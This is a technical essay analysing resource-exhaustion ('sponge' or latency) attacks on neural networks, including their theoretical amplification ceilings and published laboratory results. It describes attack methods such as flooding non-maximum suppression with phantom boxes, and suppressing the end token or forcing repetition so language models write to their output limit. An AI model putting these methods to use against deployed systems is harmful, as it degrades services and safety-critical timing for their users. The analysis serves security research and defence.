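# Potency, generality and expertise in resource-exhaustion attacks on neural networks

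## Why the same network can cost more to run on some inputs

A resource-exhaustion attack on a neural network makes the network spend more time, energy or computation on an input than it normally would. The attacker usually isn't trying to cause a wrong answer. A translation service may still return its translation and a car's camera system may still detect the pedestrian, but they may do so late or drain the battery. Research on these attacks took off around 2020, and they have since been given several names, including sponge attacks, slowdown attacks and energy-latency attacks. The plainest general term is "latency attack", which *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses for all of them, whether the victim loses time or energy.

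In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) reviewed some two dozen latency attacks, most of which exploit a single mechanism, such as the filtering step of an object detector. They argue that these specialised attacks tend to do more damage where they work, but that they work on few networks. For example, an attack on networks that skip layers can't replace one on networks that stop early. Sparsity attacks reduce the number of zeros inside a network, so that hardware which skips zeros saves less. Because much hardware exploits zeros, they judge these attacks "generally more adaptable", though less potent. They add that finding a weakness peculiar to one model takes more expertise, while a general attack may succeed less often and common security measures are more likely to catch it. They doubt that an attack can be both potent and general, calling this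 "a challenge if not impossible", and leave open how well attacks transfer between different designs.

The argument for the trade-off takes up only a paragraph and a later remark, and it rests on a reading of other people's papers. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran several attacks side by side, but only sparsity attacks, partly because methods and metrics differ too much across the other kinds. Testing the trade-off would require comparing a specialised attack with a sparsity attack on a common scale, which they did not do.

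### What it costs to run a network

Inference means running a trained network on a new input. The input passes through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights and adds up the results. Engineers measure the resources this uses in several ways. Latency is the time from input to answer. Energy is what the chip draws during that time, which comes from the battery on a phone or drone. An operation count is the number of multiplications and additions, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and is convenient because it doesn't depend on the machine.

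These measures can change by different amounts. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2025), in *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems*, tested a word-altering attack on a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model translating text. In one setting, the attack raised the operation count by 46 percent on average and the latency by 155 percent. Gu and colleagues point out that running time also depends on moving data through memory, the overhead of launching each piece of work and how requests share a batch. An operation count includes none of these. A claim that an attack "doubles the cost" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which measure doubled.

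A plain image classifier runs the same layers on every picture of a given size, so its operation count hardly depends on what the picture shows. Content matters more when engineers have designed the network, its software or its chip to do less work on easy inputs. Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a critical survey), treat these savings as the target of the attack, since a hostile input may force the system to do the work it skips on a normal one.

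### Four sources of input-dependent cost

Many networks pass each neuron's output through a function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, that turns every negative number into zero. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to a sum, and some accelerators (chips for running neural networks) skip those multiplications. Take a neuron with ten inputs. If six of them are zero, a zero-skipping chip performs four multiplications. If an attacker finds an image that leaves only two zeros, the chip performs eight. An ordinary graphics processor performs ten in both cases, because its standard routines generally do not skip arbitrary zeros. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input $x$ that maximises

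$$\sum_l \|a^{(l)}(x)\|_0$$

where $a^{(l)}(x)$ is the list of outputs of layer $l$ and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero.

Adaptive networks save computation at a larger scale, by running more or less of themselves depending on the input. Some have early exits, which are small classifiers partway through the network that end the run once one reaches a high enough confidence. Others have gates that skip whole layers or channels. A-ViT, an adaptive vision transformer, divides an image into patches and processes each as a "token". Each token accumulates a halting score from layer to layer and drops out when the score is high enough. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) explains that an image with large uniform areas lets many tokens halt early, which leaves little computation for the deep layers. A small change to the pixels can keep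 most tokens running to the end, which brings the computation back towards that of the full network.

In object detection, the work that varies with the input comes after the network itself has run. A detector tends to propose many overlapping boxes for each object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next remaining box. If a hundred boxes crowd around one dog, the first round can delete 99 of them after 99 comparisons, and NMS is finished. If none of the hundred boxes overlap, no round deletes anything, and NMS makes 99 + 98 + 97 + ... + 1 = 4,950 comparisons. In this worst case the work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so attackers try to make the detector propose many small, well-separated phantom objects with high confidence.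 Real software reduces the slowdown. It may discard low-confidence boxes beforehand, shorten the list or make many comparisons at once.

Translation systems, captioning systems and chatbots write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes another pass through the decoder, the part of the network that generates text, so longer outputs take more computation. The decoder stops when it emits an end token or reaches a length limit. An attacker can keep it running by lowering the probability of the end token at every step. Rathnasuriya and colleagues report that, in one test, doctored images lengthened the average caption from 10.7 tokens to 62. The longer captions were useless, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts, fell from 0.16 to zero.

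Whether an attack changes the network's outputs affects how easily a victim would notice it. *AESOP* (2026), a paper on attacks against chains of models, describes efficiency attacks as ones that preserve correct outputs. Many aim to do so, but Gu and colleagues more cautiously write only that a latency attack may leave the prediction unchanged. An operator who monitors only accuracy would miss the attacks that preserve correct outputs but catch others at once.

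### Putting a number on the extra cost

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as

$$A = \frac{M(x')}{m}$$

Here $x'$ is the attacker's input and $M$ is the quantity being measured, which may be latency, energy, operations, boxes or tokens. The denominator $m$ is the median of that quantity over normal inputs with the same task type and normal length, run on the same model and hardware with the same settings, batch size and load. If the attacker made the input by altering a normal one, $m$ is instead the value for the unaltered original. The ratio is about 5.8 for tokens in the captioning example. In the LLaMA example, a single attack gives ratios of about 1.5 for operations and 2.5 for latency.

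The choice of baseline can distort the ratio used to measure an attack's effect. If an experimenter compares a caption-lengthening attack with normal images that happen to produce equally long captions, the baseline depends on the attack's result, and most of the effect disappears from the ratio. A tiny baseline inflates the ratio instead. A detector that normally keeps one box and keeps forty under attack shows a factor of 40 in boxes, perhaps with no delay anyone would notice. Gu and colleagues ask researchers to state the denominator in such cases, and to report the absolute change when the baseline is zero, because the ratio is then undefined.

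Much of the literature reports percentages, which need converting to factors. An increase of 150 percent, for example, is a factor of 2.5. Papers on adaptive networks sometimes report the percentage of saved operations that an attack restores, which can badly mislead comparisons of potency because the same percentage can correspond to very different factors. Restoring 100 percent multiplies operations by 1.25 if the network normally saves a fifth of its work, and by 5 if it saves four fifths. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues complain that most metrics in the field are specific to one application and hinder a unified comparison. Their own ranking of attacks by potency has to compare results reported in these different metrics.

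The factor also distinguishes a latency attack from the older method of flooding a server with requests. A flood uses up bandwidth or connections through volume, so operators limit the number and size of requests each sender may make. A latency attack increases the work each request requires. If each crafted request takes five times as much computation as a normal one, a hundred of them load the machines like five hundred normal requests, but a filter that counts requests still counts a hundred. Gu and colleagues compare this to older attacks on ordinary software, in which a short, valid input drives a text-matching routine into its slowest behaviour. They distinguish such attacks from sending a very large file or a naturally hard problem, where the input's visible size or real difficulty accounts for the extra work.

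### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the architecture, the settings and the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only submit inputs and observe the responses. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. Rathnasuriya and Yang count inference time and energy use among the signals available to a black-box attacker, who can mount a latency attack by keeping whichever inputs take longest. The other common method is to attack a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, in the hope that the same inputs will also work on the real target.

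Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list 21 entries for published attacks at inference time, and 18 of them assume white-box access, whereas NIST describes energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access.

Knowledge of a given model also differs from expertise, which is the understanding of model, pipeline and hardware needed to devise or adapt an attack. Anyone can download the weights of an open model without knowing what NMS is, and a specialist may understand a detector's filtering step thoroughly without having access to the detector. The survey is mixed on how much expertise is needed. It calls for detailed understanding of the prediction pipeline, yet it also grants that adversaries with "a basic understanding" of adaptive methods could undermine them. Access can also be hard to classify. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues discuss an attack that manipulates the voltage on a shared chip,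 which requires close knowledge of the accelerator but none of the network running on it, and the literature classifies it as black-box.

### Three senses of generality

"Adaptable" can mean that an attacker can reuse the same method on a new target. The sparsity objective above applies to any network whose layers produce zeros, so an attacker with a new target can keep the formula and rerun the optimisation. An objective that lowers the confidence of early exits doesn't work on a network without exits. In this sense of "adaptable", the survey's ranking is plausible almost by definition, although specialised methods can also be reused. Researchers first lowered the probability of the end token in attacks on translation models, and have since done the same with image captioning, speech recognition and vision-language models.

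An attack input transfers if it was made for one network but also makes another use more resources. A reusable recipe does not guarantee this, since two networks may both have zeros to remove but respond to different images. Of the 18 white-box entries in the survey's list, six are marked as transferring to other architectures, and five of those six are specialised attacks. The list has too few sparsity attacks to show which kind transfers better, but it does not suggest that specialised inputs work on only one network. Transfer between mechanisms looks harder. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study, Müller and colleagues found that nearly uniform images leave the fewest zeros in image classifiers. Large uniform areas also let A-ViT drop tokens early. A photograph of a blank wall may therefore require a lot of computation from a classifier on a zero-skipping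 chip but little from an adaptive transformer.

The remaining sense concerns hardware. Rathnasuriya and Yang write the cost of an input as $C(N, H, x)$, where $N$ is the network, $H$ the hardware and $x$ the input. The attacker seeks the small change $\delta$ that makes $C(N, H, x+\delta)$ as large as possible, but whether the cost rises at all can depend on $H$ alone. In the neuron with ten inputs, the same image doubled the work on one chip and left it unchanged on the other. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their survey that sparsity attacks rely on zero-skipping hardware, while attacks on adaptive networks make fewer assumptions about the chip. An extra layer to run, box to compare or token to write adds work even on an ordinary processor. The ranking is therefore reversed for hardware, since many specialised attacks need a particular kind of network but work on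 the hardware most people already have, while a sparsity attack is general across networks but needs a particular kind of chip.

### Where sparsity attacks fall in the standard classification

At the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Rathnasuriya and colleagues presented a classification that later authors have taken up. It sorts attacks by the behaviour they exploit:

- computation per inference, where the amount of work within a single pass varies, as with early exits, skipped layers and zeros;
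- number of iterations, where the system repeats a step until some condition stops it, as in writing text up to an end token;
- number of outputs, where the network produces more items for a later stage to process, as when a detector floods NMS with boxes.

Rathnasuriya and Yang's June 2025 paper builds on this classification and adds a fourth behaviour, gating at the entrance to a system. A lightweight filter selects the inputs that need heavier computation, and an attacker tries to get past it. *AESOP* keeps the original three classes and extends the question from single models to whole pipelines.

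The three classes do not separate specialised attacks from general ones. Attacks on early exits, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues count as specialised, are in the same class as sparsity attacks, so ranking the classes by potency would not test their claim about the trade-off. Rathnasuriya and colleagues found that far more attacks had targeted computation per inference than the other two classes, and that most evaluations used small or synthetic datasets. They also list attacks that carry over between behaviours and architectures as future work, which fits the survey's claim that breadth is hard to achieve. The classes do differ in the maximum damage an attack can do, because a single pass can at worst use the whole network, whereas a text generator can keep writing until something stops it.

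## The most each kind of attack can gain, in theory

Each mechanism has a ceiling, an amplification factor that no attacker can exceed however well they optimise the input. If $M_{\max}$ is the most a model can cost with its present design and settings, and $m$ is its normal cost, then

$$A_{\max} = \frac{M_{\max}}{m}$$

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the greater potency of specialised attacks to their close fit to one target. Another possible explanation is that the mechanisms they target differ in how much an attack can gain at most. Some mechanisms normally use so few resources compared with their worst case that even a mediocre attack does a lot of damage, while others normally run so close to their worst case that a perfect attack would hardly matter.

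### Sparsity

Suppose that a zero-skipping chip normally saves a share $s$ of the energy it would use without skipping. The worst an attacker can do is remove every zero, which brings back the full cost. The ceiling is therefore

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

A chip that saves half its energy has a ceiling of 2. A factor of ten would require normal savings of 90 percent.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues estimated the savings for two common image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. On ordinary images, ResNet-18 used an average of 86.59 percent of the energy it would have used without skipping, so its ceiling is 1/0.8659, or about 1.15. MobileNet-V2 used 81.42 percent, so its ceiling is about 1.23. ResNet-18 used 50.57 millijoules per image and would have used about 58.4 without skipping, so a perfect attack could add less than 8 millijoules. On Tiny ImageNet,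 the ceilings are almost the same, at 1.15 and 1.24. The ceiling also varies between images, from 1.13 to 1.18 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, because an attacker who starts from an image with more zeros has more to remove.

Across ResNet-18 as a whole, only about 12 percent of the values were zero, and the energy saving was about 13 percent. Zeros were more common in the ReLU outputs, at about 41 percent. If energy fell in proportion to those zeros, the ceiling would be 1.70, so the figures above may seem low.

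Other networks leave more room for an attack to increase energy use. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that corrupts a classifier's training and raised its energy use to as much as 1.57 times the normal level in a chip simulator. The chip can't use more energy than it would if it skipped no operations, so that network must normally have used at most 64 percent of that maximum. Object detectors seem to leave less room. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) failed to slow down YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, with a sparsity attack. They explain that on most images the vast majority of YOLO's internal values are already non-zero, which would put the ceiling close to 1.

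### Adaptive networks

An adaptive network uses the most computation when it runs every layer on every part of the input. Suppose a network has twelve layers that each need the same amount of computation. An attack can at most triple the computation for an image that normally exits after layer 4, and can multiply it by at most 1.2 for one that normally exits after layer 10. The exits and gates also need some computation, so an attacked adaptive network can use slightly more than an ordinary network of the same size.

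With the ceiling, one can convert the share of saved operations that an attack restores into an amplification factor. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues take a formula for this share from an attack on vision transformers called SlowFormer:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{attack}} - F_{\min}}{F_{\max} - F_{\min}}$$

where $F_{\min}$ is the operation count on the normal input, $F_{\max}$ is that of the full network and $F_{\text{attack}}$ is the count under attack. Solving for $F_{\text{attack}}$ and dividing by $F_{\min}$ gives the amplification factor:

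$$A = 1 + S\,(A_{\max} - 1)$$

If the ceiling is 1.25, an attacker who goes from restoring 80 percent of the saved operations to restoring all of them raises the factor only from 1.20 to 1.25. Gu and colleagues report that GradAuto, an attack on networks that skip layers or channels, already restores all the saved operations on average, so an attacker using it has no room to improve.

Attacks on adaptive networks are specialised, but their ceiling has the same form as the ceiling on sparsity attacks. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues acknowledge that the network's maximum energy consumption limits both. An adaptive network that normally saves a fifth of its work has a ceiling of 1.25, close to MobileNet-V2's 1.23. Specialising therefore doesn't make an attack potent unless the mechanism it targets normally saves a lot of work.

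A test of DeepSloth, an attack on early exits, shows how much the relative slowdown depends on the normal latency. The researchers split a network between a small device, which handled the easy images, and a cloud server, which finished the hard ones. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack sent nearly all images to the cloud and raised the average latency to about 11 milliseconds on both datasets tested. On CIFAR-10, where the normal latency was 0.5 milliseconds, this was about a 22-fold increase. On Tiny ImageNet, the increase was only about 1.5-fold, because far fewer images normally finished on the device and the normal latency was already 7.4 milliseconds.

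Neural ODEs are one of two kinds of adaptive model that don't fit the simple rule. They replace a stack of layers with a solver that calculates in steps and takes smaller ones where the calculation is difficult. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps, so the most an attack can gain depends on the smallest step or the largest number of steps that the software allows.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". The number of operations per token is the same whichever experts the model picks, so the ceiling on operations is 1. An attack can still increase the running time if the experts sit on different chips. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses two per token. If each expert has its own chip, evenly spread traffic gives every chip a quarter of the tokens. An input that sends every token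 to the same two experts quadruples the load on two chips and leaves the other six idle, so the ceiling on the expert stage's running time is 4. Gu and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that raised Mixtral's total latency by a factor of 3.06.

### Non-maximum suppression

NMS does very little work on a typical image compared with its worst case. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, divide the versions that run on graphics processors into four steps. If $n$ is the number of candidate boxes, NMS does the following:

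1. It discards boxes with low confidence, which means looking at each box once. The work grows with $n$.
2. It sorts the rest by confidence, and the work grows with $n \log n$.
3. It calculates how much each box overlaps every other box. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the work grows with $n^2$.
4. It goes down the sorted list and deletes the duplicates of each box it keeps. At worst, this also grows with $n^2$.

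Doubling the number of boxes doubles the work of the first step and quadruples the work of the third. With thousands of boxes, the two quadratic steps take nearly all the time. A graphics processor usually calculates all the overlaps at once, so it does much of the work even if the boxes are duplicates.

Chen and colleagues checked this by timing NMS on made-up boxes. In one test all the boxes were identical, in another NMS could delete none of them, and in a third they were random. The time grew roughly with the square of $n$ in all three tests. It was about twice as long when NMS could delete nothing as when all the boxes were identical. They summarise the result as

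$$T_{\text{NMS}} = s\,(n^2 + bn)$$

where $b$ is the number of boxes that survive and $s$ is a constant that depends on the hardware. If every box survives, then $b = n$ and the time is $2sn^2$. If hardly any survive, it is about $sn^2$. Keeping phantom boxes from overlapping can therefore at most double the time, whereas adding candidates raised it by up to 20 times in the same tests.

The comparisons in successive rounds add up rather than multiply, so five boxes need 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues mistakenly give a much higher worst case, in which the work grows with the factorial of $n$. The factorial of five is 120.

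The detector's design limits $n$. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, YOLOv5 uses three grids, with 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, and proposes three boxes per cell. That makes 25,200 boxes and about 318 million pairs. YOLOv8 proposes one box per cell, which makes 8,400 boxes and about 35 million pairs, a ninth as many. Doubling the image's width and height has a larger effect, giving four times as many boxes and sixteen times as many pairs.

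To turn this into a ceiling on time, one also needs to know the hardware. Chen and colleagues note that with few boxes, fixed overheads take up most of the time, and NMS takes about equally long whatever the value of $n$. Only above some threshold $N$ does the time grow with the square. If $n_{\max}$ is the most boxes the detector can propose, and a normal image stays below the threshold, the ceiling for the NMS stage is about

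$$A_{\max} \approx \left(\frac{n_{\max}}{N}\right)^2$$

For a hypothetical processor with a threshold of 5,000 boxes, the ceiling would be about 25 for YOLOv5 and 2.8 for YOLOv8.

The square law is a rough guide. In one of Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the attack raised the number of candidates from 80 to 19,200, a 240-fold increase. The square law predicts that NMS would take 57,600 times as long, but its time rose only from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds, a factor of 17. Overheads explain most of the difference, though perhaps not all of it. Between 9,000 and 19,200 candidates, the time rose by a factor of 2.9, while the square law predicts 4.6. The slowdown also varies with the software and device. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that the Overload attack multiplied running time by 1.1 to 13.5 across the versions tested.

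### Why the position of a cap matters

Engineers can lower these ceilings by capping the number of items a system handles, but the cap has to take effect before the heavy computation is finished. Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits the items entering a compute-heavy stage, from an output cap (they call it an "emission cap"), which limits the items leaving it. Ultralytics, the software that many people use to run YOLO, has both. Its admission cap lets 30,000 boxes into NMS, more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 proposes at the usual image size, so it never takes effect. Its output cap keeps 300 detections by default, but it applies only after NMS has finished comparing boxes, so it saves no work. Stopping NMS once it had kept $K$ boxes could avoid most of the comparisons in the deletion step, but the standard software doesn't do this.

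An output cap reduces the work of the next stage. In a self-driving car, this is often a tracker, which follows objects through a video by comparing each new detection with the objects it already knows. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can partly get around the cap. Trackers remember a lost object for $R$ frames in case it reappears. If the detector passes on at most $d$ detections per frame, an attacker can fill the tracker's memory with up to $Rd$ phantom objects, and the tracker then makes up to $Rd^2$ comparisons per frame. With 300 detections and a memory of 30 frames, that is 2.7 million comparisons, against 90,000 if the tracker remembered only one frame. The maximum is somewhat lower for the many trackers that accept a new object only after seeing it in several frames.

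Ma and colleagues also argue that the cap on detections limits NMS to about $d^2$ comparisons, but that is true only if the cap comes before NMS. If the cap applies to the output, as in Ultralytics, an attacker can overload both stages.

### Text generation

Since the cost grows with the length of the output, the ceiling for a text generator is roughly

$$A_{\max} \approx \frac{L_{\max}}{L_{\text{normal}}}$$

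where $L_{\max}$ is the output limit and $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the normal output length. Here an output cap does limit the work, because the decoder can't write a token without doing the computation for it.

The ceiling for an attack on a text generator depends heavily on how people configure and use the model. Gu and colleagues cite a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens. If a sentence normally translates into 20 tokens, an attack on one of these models can stretch the output to at most 25 to 30 times its normal length. An operator who lowers the limit to 60 tokens reduces that ceiling to 3 times without changing the model. A chatbot that normally writes 500 tokens and has a limit of 1,000 has a ceiling of only 2 times.

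This estimate leaves out two things. First, the model has to process the input regardless of output length, which lowers the ceiling. If processing the input takes as much computation as generating 20 tokens, the ceiling for a 500-token limit falls from 25 to (20 + 500)/(20 + 20) = 13. Second, later tokens tend to take more computation because the decoder attends to all the earlier ones, which raises the ceiling. If the computation per token rises steadily to one and a half times its initial value by token 500, the ceiling is about 31 when input processing is ignored.

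Brachemi Meftah and colleagues warn that resource use could grow without bound if nobody sets a token limit. In practice, another limit usually ends the run, such as a timeout or the context window, the most text a model can process at once.

The attacker's skill matters with text generators. LoopLLM, an attack by Gu and colleagues that traps a model in repetition, reaches over 90 percent of the output limit. Attacks that only suppress the end token reached about 20 percent in the same comparison. With a limit of 500 tokens and a normal output of 20, LoopLLM would multiply the output by more than 22 and the other attacks would multiply it by about 5. Even 5 is far above the 1.15 and 1.23 that a perfect sparsity attack could achieve on the two classifiers. The exact ratio means little because the factors for text generators measure tokens and those for classifiers measure energy, but the gap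 is too large for better optimisation to close.

### From one stage to the whole pipeline

Most systems do other work besides the stage under attack. Suppose that a pipeline normally takes time $T$ and that one stage accounts for a share $f$ of it. The other stages take $(1-f)T$, with or without the attack. The attacked stage normally takes $fT$ and now takes $AfT$. Adding the two parts and dividing by $T$ gives the factor for the whole pipeline:

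$$A_{\text{pipeline}} = (1-f) + fA = 1 + f(A-1)$$

If a stage that takes 6 percent of a pipeline's time becomes 450 times slower, the whole pipeline becomes about 28 times slower (1 + 0.06 × 449). Gu and colleagues quote similar averages for SlowTrack, 453.8 for the tracking stage and 28.4 for the full pipeline.

The formula fits Shapira and colleagues' video test exactly. A normal frame took 24.7 milliseconds, of which NMS took 3. Under attack, the frame took 62.2 milliseconds and NMS took 40.5. The share of NMS was thus about 12 percent and its own factor was 13.5, which gives 2.52 for the pipeline, and 62.2/24.7 is also 2.52. (They call this a 251 percent increase, but a factor of 2.52 is an increase of 152 percent.)

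The formula can also be used to compare different attacks. In a detector like this one, the network takes about 88 percent of the time. If it ran on a zero-skipping chip and an attack could slow it by a factor of at most 1.15, a perfect sparsity attack would slow the whole pipeline by a factor of 1.13. An attacker could do the same by making NMS about 2.1 times slower, far less than the 13.5 that Shapira and colleagues achieved. The NMS attack can therefore slow the pipeline more, even though it affects a much smaller share of the running time, because the sparsity attack's ceiling is so low.

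The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that only one of them slows down. If an attack slows several stages, each contributes its own term $f_i(A_i - 1)$. If a stage runs alongside a longer one, it can slow down to some extent without adding any delay. For example, a 10-millisecond stage next to a 40-millisecond stage can take four times as long before it delays the result. If an attack triggers a stage that normally doesn't run, $f$ is zero and the formula leaves out the time that stage takes, so one has to add it in milliseconds.

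### When a slowdown misses a deadline

In a car or a robot, a slowdown may do no harm until a result arrives too late. If the deadline is $D$, the attack causes a miss when $T[1 + f(A-1)] > D$. Rearranging gives the factor that the attacked stage has to exceed:

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

In Shapira and colleagues' test, the work outside NMS took 21.7 milliseconds. A system that processes 30 frames per second has about 33.3 milliseconds for each, so NMS would have to grow from 3 to 11.6 milliseconds, a factor of 3.9, before the system missed its deadline. The attack easily exceeded that. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, NMS would have to reach 78.3 milliseconds, a factor of 26, and the same attack would not make the system miss the deadline on an average frame.

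If the ceiling is below the required factor, no attacker can cause a missed deadline by slowing that stage alone. When the network makes up the whole pipeline, $f$ is 1 and the condition becomes $A > D/T$. A deadline that allows 20 percent more time than the network normally needs is then safe from a sparsity attack with a ceiling of 1.15. Battery life has no such threshold, so any increase in energy use shortens it. An increase by a factor of 1.15 shortens it by about 13 percent if the network uses all the power.

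Small factors can matter more on a shared server, because requests wait for one another. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average response time is $S/(1-\rho)$, where $S$ is the time needed to process one request and $\rho$ is the share of time the server is busy. If a server is busy 80 percent of the time and attackers make every request take 1.15 times as long, the server becomes busy 92 percent of the time and the average response time nearly triples. An attacker who controls only some of the requests would achieve less. Gu and colleagues cite a case study in which an attack multiplied the demand on a shared cloud service by 2.16. The 99th-percentile response time for ordinary users rose by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

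### Whether an attacker can reach the ceiling

This arithmetic doesn't show that any input reaches the ceiling, let alone that an attacker could find one. A sparsity attack reaches its ceiling only if every neuron gives a non-zero output at the same time, which can be impossible. Suppose that one neuron outputs $x - y$ when this is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same with $y - x$. At least one of the two outputs is then zero for every input. Many neurons in real networks also conflict, though rarely as completely as these two, so the true maximum for ResNet-18 may be well below 1.15.

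Attacks on NMS have come much closer to the limit. In an appendix to *Overload*, Chen and colleagues report that a typical attacked image made YOLOv8 propose 8,313 of its 8,400 possible boxes. Reaching all 8,400 would add only about 2 percent to the number of pairs of boxes. But the same method produced only about 300 to 1,000 boxes on SSD, another detector that uses NMS. SSD makes each box's class probabilities add up to one, and Chen and colleagues think this makes the attack depend more on the image and the chosen class. They suspect an attack designed for SSD would do better.

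## Laboratory tests of attacks on sparsity

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to remove zeros from image classifiers and to make language models process and write more tokens. They increased the energy use of some language models about 30-fold, but raised that of image classifiers by only a few percent. The results are easier to compare than most in this field because one laboratory produced both, using the same equipment and largely the same search method.

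### The same search on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues mainly used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random strings or images and scores each one by the resources the model uses to process it. It keeps the highest-scoring inputs, combines them in pairs, makes a few random changes and repeats. For text, it joins the left part of one string to the right part of another, and for images, it takes some pixels from each. A black-box attacker can use measured time or energy as the score. With white-box access, the researchers used an estimate of the number of operations instead.

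On the image classifiers they also tried a gradient method, which uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to maximise

$$\sum_l \|a^{(l)}(x)\|_2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared outputs of layer $l$. This requires the model's weights. It also requires an input that can change smoothly, which rules out text.

They measured energy use on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia graphics card, and used a simulator to estimate it for a chip that skips zeros. The simulator counts multiplications and memory accesses and assigns each an amount of energy. Fetching a number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as multiplying two numbers, so the estimate depends heavily on memory traffic.

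For the language models, the graphics card's energy use rose by factors of 1.11 to 30.8 across 13 combinations of task and input length, and four of those factors exceeded 20. With inputs of the same length, energy use rose by a factor of 4.3 for an English-French translator and 27.8 for an English-German one. Latency usually rose somewhat less than energy use, and on a few short classification tasks it didn't rise at all.

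Part of the increase comes from the tokeniser, which stores common words whole and splits unfamiliar strings into pieces. In one example, a single typing error raised the token count of a 16-letter word from four to seven. The search also found inputs that made translators write far longer outputs. The search's contribution varied by task. On a benchmark about resolving pronouns, random strings raised energy use 13.5 times, and the search only doubled that. On the English-German translator, random strings raised it only 1.55 times, so nearly all of the 27.8-fold increase came from the search.

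These factors also depend on the baseline. In a second test of the English-German translator, Shumailov and colleagues reported a factor of 40.9, compared with 27.8 in the first. The energy used under attack was only 9 percent higher. Most of the difference came from the normal sentences, which used 26 percent less energy.

They attacked seven ready-made image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The gradient method raised the simulated energy use by 1.2 to 3.6 percent. The genetic algorithm raised it by at most 2.1 percent, and its images for MobileNet-V2 took 0.7 percent less energy to process than ordinary photographs. Random noise, which increased the energy use of language models, took up to 5 percent less energy to classify than photographs did.

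The attacks gained only a few percent, even though more seemed possible in most of the networks. Shumailov and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the share of non-zero values by finding which neurons output zero for every possible image. In DenseNet-121, the gradient method raised the share from 80.4 to 82.6 percent, close to the limit of 82.9. In the other six networks, it achieved less than a quarter of the increase that the limit allows. The true maximum may be lower, since the calculation ignores conflicts between neurons, but the attacks may also have been poor at finding it.

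Effects this small are hard to confirm on real machines. The graphics card's energy readings varied by more than 15 percent as it heated up and cooled down, so Shumailov and colleagues couldn't evaluate the attack on that card. On the server processor, they found a statistically clear increase of 1.5 percent for MobileNet-V2.

The contrast between text and images fits the survey's claim that sparsity attacks are less potent. It doesn't support the idea that potency takes expertise, since the same genetic algorithm, with small adjustments, produced both results. But the model and the task changed along with the type of attack, so the experiment doesn't show how a specialised attack and a sparsity attack would compare on the same network.

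### Removing zeros while keeping the label

The images that Shumailov and colleagues generated look artificial, and a person would notice them. Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, instead started from a normal image and looked for a change that removes zeros but leaves the classifier's answer as it was. Their attack minimises

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_l W_l \sum_n \tanh\!\big(\beta\, a^{(l)}_n(x)\big) \;+\; c\,\mathcal{L}_{ce}(x)$$

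The first term is a smooth count of the non-zero values, because tanh is 0 at zero and rises quickly towards 1, more steeply for larger $\beta$. The $n$-th value entering layer $l$ is $a^{(l)}_n$, $k$ is the number of neurons, and the weight $W_l$ is larger for layers that take more time or energy. The second term grows when the classifier's output moves away from the label it gave the original image, whether or not that label was right. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

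Because tanh levels off, switching on a silent neuron lowers the total much more than making an active one stronger. The gradient method in *Sponge Examples* lacks this property. If two neurons output 10 and 0, their norm is 10. If they output 1 and 1, the norm is only 1.4, although a zero-skipping chip has twice as many values to process. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) criticised the older objective for this reason.

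Krithivasan and colleagues tested four image classifiers on a simulator of Cnvlutin, a zero-skipping accelerator. In one set of tests, they allowed only changes to the images that were too small to see. In the other, they allowed any change that kept the label, reasoning that nobody inspects the images a self-driving car receives.

| Average factor (range over four networks) | Small changes | Any change |
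|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the share of zeros | 1.25 (1.16–1.52) | 1.70 (1.55–1.82) |
| Increase in latency | 1.19 (1.12–1.43) | 1.48 (1.37–1.59) |
| Increase in energy × latency | 1.32 (1.18–1.67) | 1.79 (1.51–1.99) |

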